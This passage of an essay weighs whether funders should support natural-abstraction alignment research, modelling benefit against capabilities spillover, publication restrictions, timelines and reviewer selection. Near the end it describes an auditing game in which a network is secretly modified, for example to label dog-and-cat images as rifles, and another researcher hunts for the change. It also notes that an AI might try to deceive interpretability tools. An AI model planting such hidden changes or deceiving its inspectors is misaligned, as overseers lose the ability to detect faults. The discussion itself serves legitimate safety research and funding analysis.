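Of these options, publishing the description and sharing the algorithm with a small group seems best for now, because the theory would still get the criticism it most needs. The researchers should agree on a stopping point before they reach it, since excitement about a result will make it harder to judge fairly. A reasonable stopping point would be the first time a method based on natural latents clearly beats an ordinary one on real data. By then, developers would already have the published theorems, so the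 pause would gain time only if the last step from theorem to algorithm is difficult.

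## Does the spillover worry change the case for funding the research?

The spillover worry changes the case for funding if an unfinished theory would help developers more than it helps alignment researchers. If the research could only succeed completely or fail completely, a lower chance of success would make the decision less important but wouldn't change the right answer. If the research could also partly succeed, a lower chance of complete success could mean that the grant should be expected to do more harm than good.

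### A model of the decision

Suppose the research succeeds with probability p. Success lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by A percentage points because people use the theory for safety, and raises it by C percentage points through spillover. Failure changes nothing. Before the cost of the grant, the expected value is

p × (A − C)

Lowering the estimated chance of success from 10% to 1% makes the research's expected net effect ten times smaller but can't change its sign. A low chance of success may be a good reason to spend the money on something else, but it doesn't show whether the research is harmful.

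Partial success breaks this rule. The figures in the table are invented to show how.

| Outcome | Probability | Benefit (A) | Harm (C) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.03 |
| Full success | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | +0.04 |
| Failure | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial success here means a description of natural summaries that suggests a better training objective but is too unreliable to use for reading an AI's concepts. Full success includes a measuring tool that people can trust. The total is +0.01 percentage points, or a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe.

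Suppose a sceptic gives full success a probability of only 0.01 and agrees with everything else. Full success then contributes 0.02, and the total is −0.01. The break-even probability is 0.015. Nobody can estimate the chance of a theoretical breakthrough well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so a funder using inputs like these wouldn't know whether the grant did good or harm.

Careful publication could help a lot. If withholding some results halves both harms and costs a tenth of both benefits, the original total becomes

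0.10 × (0.09 − 0.2) + 0.02 × (2.7 − 0.5) ≈ +0.03

The sceptic's total also becomes positive, at about +0.01, and the break-even probability falls to 0.005. In this example, the publication policy matters slightly more than the disagreement between the optimist and the sceptic. But this assumes that secrecy works. If developers can get most of what they need from the published theorems, withholding the rest might reduce the harms by only a tenth too, and the original total would fall slightly, to +0.009.

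### How much could the theory help safety?

Wentworth argues that A is large because most alignment plans get stuck on abstraction at some point. *The Plan − 2023 Version* compares the situation to building a solid-state amplifier in 1940. An engineer couldn't have known which design would work, but almost any design would have required fast prototyping and a way to see the electric fields inside the device. Wentworth calls a problem shared by many plans a robust bottleneck. Solving one can help even if nobody has yet thought of the plan that eventually works.

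Wentworth's examples go beyond reading neural networks. To define self-reproduction, a researcher has to say when one thing in a physical simulation of bacteria is a copy of another, though no two match atom for atom. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a latent variable in that person's head, so giving an AI the same goal requires connecting that variable to something in the world. Wentworth also guesses that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, so he expects a theory of abstraction to help people work out what they want from an AI.

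The length of this list is also a reason for caution. Nearly every hard question involves concepts, and a theory of which concepts are natural could leave most of each question unanswered. Wentworth's experimental support is thin. He searched for a simple probabilistic model in equations describing how *E. coli* bacteria respond to chemicals, but the search was numerically unstable because his definition allowed too many answers. He thinks abstraction could supply some of the missing constraints, but the experiment shows only that they were missing.

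He also expects even partial progress to be worth more than anything else he could do, which conflicts with the small benefit the table gives to partial success. In the sceptic's version, raising that benefit from 0.1 to 0.2 would bring the total back to zero.

One argument on his side is that a theory doesn't have to be exact. Let U be what people want and M a measure of it that is never wrong by more than ε. If an AI chooses whatever scores highest on M, then

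U(choice) ≥ M(choice) − ε ≥ M(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε

where "best" is the option people would most want. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. But the error has to stay small everywhere, including in strange situations that a powerful AI might create. Wentworth stresses this condition himself. An incomplete theory seems likely to work well in some places and badly in others, which would be much less of a problem for a developer who only wants better average scores. So the low benefit in the table is defensible, though this is an inference and Wentworth would probably reject it.

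Byrnes thinks the main difficulty lies elsewhere, in choosing the AI's reward function. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that human-level AI will come from a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex, and that rewards will shape what it wants. Its developers won't know what to put in the slot in their code labelled "reward function". While the AI is weak, they can try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. He expects that method to fail catastrophically once the AI is powerful enough.

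Byrnes spent 2025 on two kinds of solution, and he sees severe problems with both. One gives the AI particular desires directly, and the other builds a reward function modelled on human social instincts, such as compassion. A theory of abstraction might help with the direct approach, because developers would have to find a concept before they could make the AI want it. But Byrnes worries mostly about what happens afterwards, when the AI keeps learning and applies its concepts to situations nobody considered. The review doesn't mention natural abstraction, so using it as an objection to Wentworth is an inference, but it suggests that even a complete theory might leave the larger problem unsolved. Byrnes has kept this emphasis. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his 2026 revision makes the design of reward functions a priority and expands his criticism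 of relying on interpretability alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has a similar doubt. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth guessed that their main disagreement was about whether AI systems would share human concepts. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expected some overlap on concepts like electrons, but much less on concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, as human values do. He thought more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning could reliably make an AI pursue the right concept even if the AI had it, which he doubted.

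Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and one of his hopes is to write the goal into the AI's search process. Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* debated whether that makes sense by imagining the same operation on a human. One thought that enough research might make it possible to edit someone to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but doubted that a simple edit could keep a person alone on an island working on it for much of 50 years, because they would keep asking why they were doing it. Another pointed out that people can easily make good plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that planning is at least partly separate from wanting. If the first commenter is right, the theory could still help people inspect an AI's concepts before releasing it, but A would be much smaller.

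Disagreement about the natural abstraction hypothesis can also change the sign of the total. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts, as Wentworth understands it, is right. Suppose full success requires the hypothesis to be true, and the table's 0.02 for full success comes from someone who considers the hypothesis 85% likely. Someone who considers it 40% likely would then put full success at about 0.009. If partial success is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, the total becomes about −0.01.

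Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in worlds where the hypothesis fails, which makes this less bleak because spillover can add at most one percentage point to that risk. Spillover could also make the catastrophe happen sooner, but the model doesn't include the years lost.

A also depends on what would happen without the research. A former MIRI researcher recalled in the comments on Wentworth's post that Yudkowsky once expected developers to solve the problem of matching concepts on their own while building more capable systems. Wentworth gives about a 10% chance that human concepts plus ordinary training on feedback will be enough for alignment. In either case, the theory would add less to safety than a count of its uses suggests. If developers found the same ideas on their own, C would also be smaller.

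Existing interpretability tools may also do part of the job. In the same comments, one reader argued in 2024 that researchers had already extracted recognisable human concepts from large language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many separate features. One such study's first author disagreed. A feature in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" really responded to phrases like "don't stop", and 16 million features from GPT-4 captured only about 10% of its performance, measured in equivalent training computation. A theory therefore still had plenty to add in 2024, but A shrinks as these tools improve without one.

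### Could a faster path still be a safer one?

Even a large C may be acceptable if the systems that developers build faster are also easier to align. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger presents this argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, agreed that his work probably sped up capabilities but was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed the harm.

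He reasoned that the harm would come with one of the main benefits. If understanding networks lets people design better ones than automatic search does, capabilities will advance faster, but developers will also start building systems they understand. If it doesn't, capabilities will speed up little, and people can still use the tools to look for faults.

Hubinger added in the discussion of the post that there are many ways to build human-level AI, which differ in how long they take and in how easy the resulting systems are to align. Research on transparency opens up new ways that produce systems that are easier to align. Some of these may also be faster, and developers who care only about speed will choose the fastest. If the fastest way is also a safer one, everyone is better off.

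Suppose the current approach to AI development carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A new method brings powerful AI a year earlier, which adds two percentage points because there is less time for safety work. It also makes the systems easier to inspect, which removes five, so the risk falls to 17%. If developers adopt the faster training but skip the inspection, the risk rises to 22%. The argument therefore works only if the safety benefit comes automatically with faster training, or if developers choose to adopt both.

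A theory of abstraction might meet this condition in some forms. An objective that rewarded natural summaries in a standard, readable format would produce networks that are easier to inspect, whether or not the developer cared about inspecting them. A fast method for generating realistic detail from a summary wouldn't meet the condition. Nor would an objective that made training cheaper without settling how the network stores its summaries, and an incomplete theory seems more likely to produce an objective of this kind.

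Other participants had related doubts. One imagined that completely opaque systems can't reach general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger answered that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods can probably do so too. A second participant pointed out that theorists' explanations also help experimenters narrow the search for better designs, and the experimenters then build a new generation of systems that nobody understands. This is close to the partial success in the table, and Hubinger's answer about evolution doesn't address it.

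Olah also hoped for what he called microscope AI, a predictive model that people study for its knowledge but don't allow to act. Ruthenis's readable world-model is a similar idea. But Olah agreed that such systems would probably be less competitive than agents. That would give developers a reason to build agents instead, and the safer approach would then do little good.

### Must the work help safety more than capabilities?

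Many people in AI safety use a stricter test called differential progress, which requires a research project to help safety more than it helps capabilities. Work that advances alignment by a month and capabilities by three months fails this test, even if the alignment result is good in itself. Bostrom introduced the general idea in 2002, arguing that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

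A month of alignment progress is hard to compare with a month of capabilities progress. It might be worth more than three months of capabilities progress if it solves a problem that nothing else would, or far less if it improves a method that will never matter. If both are measured by their effect on catastrophic risk, the research is worth funding only if the reduction from alignment progress (A) exceeds the increase from capabilities progress (C).

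Whether the research passes the rule depends on how far it gets. In the table, full success passes easily, with a benefit of 3 against a harm of 1, but partial success fails, with a benefit of 0.1 against a harm of 0.4. A researcher can't choose to reach only full success, so a funder has to judge the whole project. Its expected benefit is 0.07 and its expected harm is 0.06, so it passes narrowly.

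A funder has good reason to want a wider margin of benefit over harm, because researchers tend to believe in their own work and other people bear most of the harm if they are wrong. When the researchers in the example withhold results, the expected benefit is 0.063 and the expected harm is 0.03, so the project would pass even if the funder required twice as much benefit as harm.

Theories of representation, and safety research on model internals, seem to have had modest spillovers so far. That supports a small C for partial success, perhaps below 0.4, but is much weaker evidence about full success.

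### A small field and limited time

Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* lists four names for this research: Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. It estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers, so a grant that funds one more would enlarge it by 10% to 100%, compared with 0.1% in a field of 1,000. The field's small size increases both the benefit and the harm of each grant, so it isn't by itself a reason to fund the research.

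The sums are small too. Ruthenis writes in *Research Agenda* that $40,000 would support him for a year, and that he could probably use $1 million a year by hiring ten mathematicians and engineers. At that scale, the possible harm matters much more than the cost of the grant.

Refusing a grant also may not stop the research. Wentworth was already considering a commercial product when he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. A researcher who can't get a grant may depend more on customers or take a job with a developer. In that case, a grant that lets them work slowly and share results carefully could reduce spillover.

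Short timelines can make the balance of benefit and risk worse. Suppose developers would need two years to turn a finished theory into a better training method, and alignment researchers would need four years to turn it into tools they trust. If dangerously capable AI is ten years away, both groups have time. If it is one year away, neither does, and the theory hardly matters. If it is three years away, the developers would have their method, but the alignment researchers would still be building their tools.

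The harm is also smaller if powerful AI is already close. A method that cuts the remaining time by a fifth brings powerful AI forward by two years if it was ten years away, but by only about seven months if it was three years away. Each lost month might matter more in the second case, though, because alignment researchers would have spent it working with systems much more like the dangerous ones.

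In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth said he would change strategy only if timelines fell to about 18–24 months. He would allow that long to assemble the best available understanding into something usable, though he expected the work to take less than a year. Until then, he thought people should keep reducing their basic confusions. The 2025 update still called for staying with foundational work until very late.

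His position makes sense if incomplete understanding is useful for alignment. If partial success helps developers more than it helps alignment, a funder should become more cautious as timelines shorten, because the research is less likely to fully succeed in time. A funder could still pay for work that makes existing results more useful for alignment, such as testing whether natural latents help people find faults in a real network.

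### How can a funder judge work it may not see?

Expert opinion is an unreliable guide to whether a project is harmful. Byrnes writes in a footnote to his 2025 review that practically everyone in the field thinks many other people's projects would make things worse if they succeeded. He thinks this about many others' projects and supposes they think it about his. A funder who asks reviewers whether a project is good may therefore mostly learn which school of thought the reviewers belong to.

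A funder would do better to ask each reviewer to estimate separately how likely partial and full success are, and how much benefit and harm each would bring. Two reviewers may oppose the same grant for different reasons, one because they think the theory will never work and the other because they fear its success would speed up AI capabilities. Only the second reviewer's objection is about spillover, and conditions on publication might address it.

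Finding the reviewers is harder. Ruthenis links to a fuller write-up for potential funders and suggests Wentworth as a reference. Wentworth understands the subject better than almost anyone, but he works on a related programme and shares many of Ruthenis's assumptions. A funder should also pay someone who knows the mathematics but doubts the approach, such as a specialist in program induction, to write a review.

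If a result is very sensitive, the funder can test what a method does without seeing how it works. The Clarity team, Olah's group at OpenAI, measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a neural network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong.

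A funder could play this game with a team that keeps its theory private. If each of ten networks contains one of 20 possible changes, a team that guessed at random would identify half a change on average, so a team that identified eight would clearly have something that works. A second team should try the same networks with public tools, to show whether the private theory adds anything. The UK AI Security Institute funds outside research through its Alignment Project and also tests AI models itself, so it could probably run such a trial more easily than a small grant-maker.

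The game doesn't test how well the tools work on an AI that is trying to deceive them. It also measures only benefit, not spillover. To measure spillover, the funder could ask a trusted engineer to check privately whether the method trains networks with less data or computation than ordinary training.

Purely theoretical work needs earlier milestones. Wentworth and Lorell often check their ideas against a simulated rigid object that a computer can represent as connected particles, as a grid of cells that light up where the object is, or on a mesh that changes over time. A good theory should make it possible to identify the same object in all three. A funder could ask for a demonstration like this before paying for the next stage. A successful demonstration would show progress on representation, which matters for capabilities as well as alignment, so the funder should then review the publication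 plan as well as release the next payment.

### What could a grant require?

The most useful condition would be a written publication plan, agreed before the work starts. It should specify which results the researchers will publish freely, which they will first show to named reviewers, and what would make them stop and consult the funder. The plan should also cover products, licences and job offers, because a developer can acquire an unpublished method through any of these.

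The funder could release the money in stages and reconsider after partial success. In the original example, suppose researchers always reach partial success before full success. If the funder could then stop the work and keep the partial results private, it would avoid some of the harm but lose the chance of full success. It should stop only if that chance no longer justifies the risk, and the chance may well have risen, since partial success is evidence that the approach works.

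Grant conditions are hard to enforce once the money is spent. A funder can refuse to renew a grant, but the researcher will still know the result, and a $40,000 grant gives the funder little influence over someone who could sell that result for millions. The researcher's good judgement therefore matters more than strict terms. Funders can look for evidence of it, such as whether an applicant has ever held back a result, asked for advice before posting one, or admitted that an earlier decision was wrong.

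The number of funders also matters. In 2025, Ruthenis expected only the Long-Term Future Fund to support him, and wanted others because a change in its priorities would leave him "completely at sea". A researcher with a single funder has a strong reason to follow its conditions, but no protection against its mistakes. When several funders act separately, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic one, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Funders could reduce the problem by telling one another, with the applicant's permission, when they have rejected a project because of spillover and which part of the estimate worried them.
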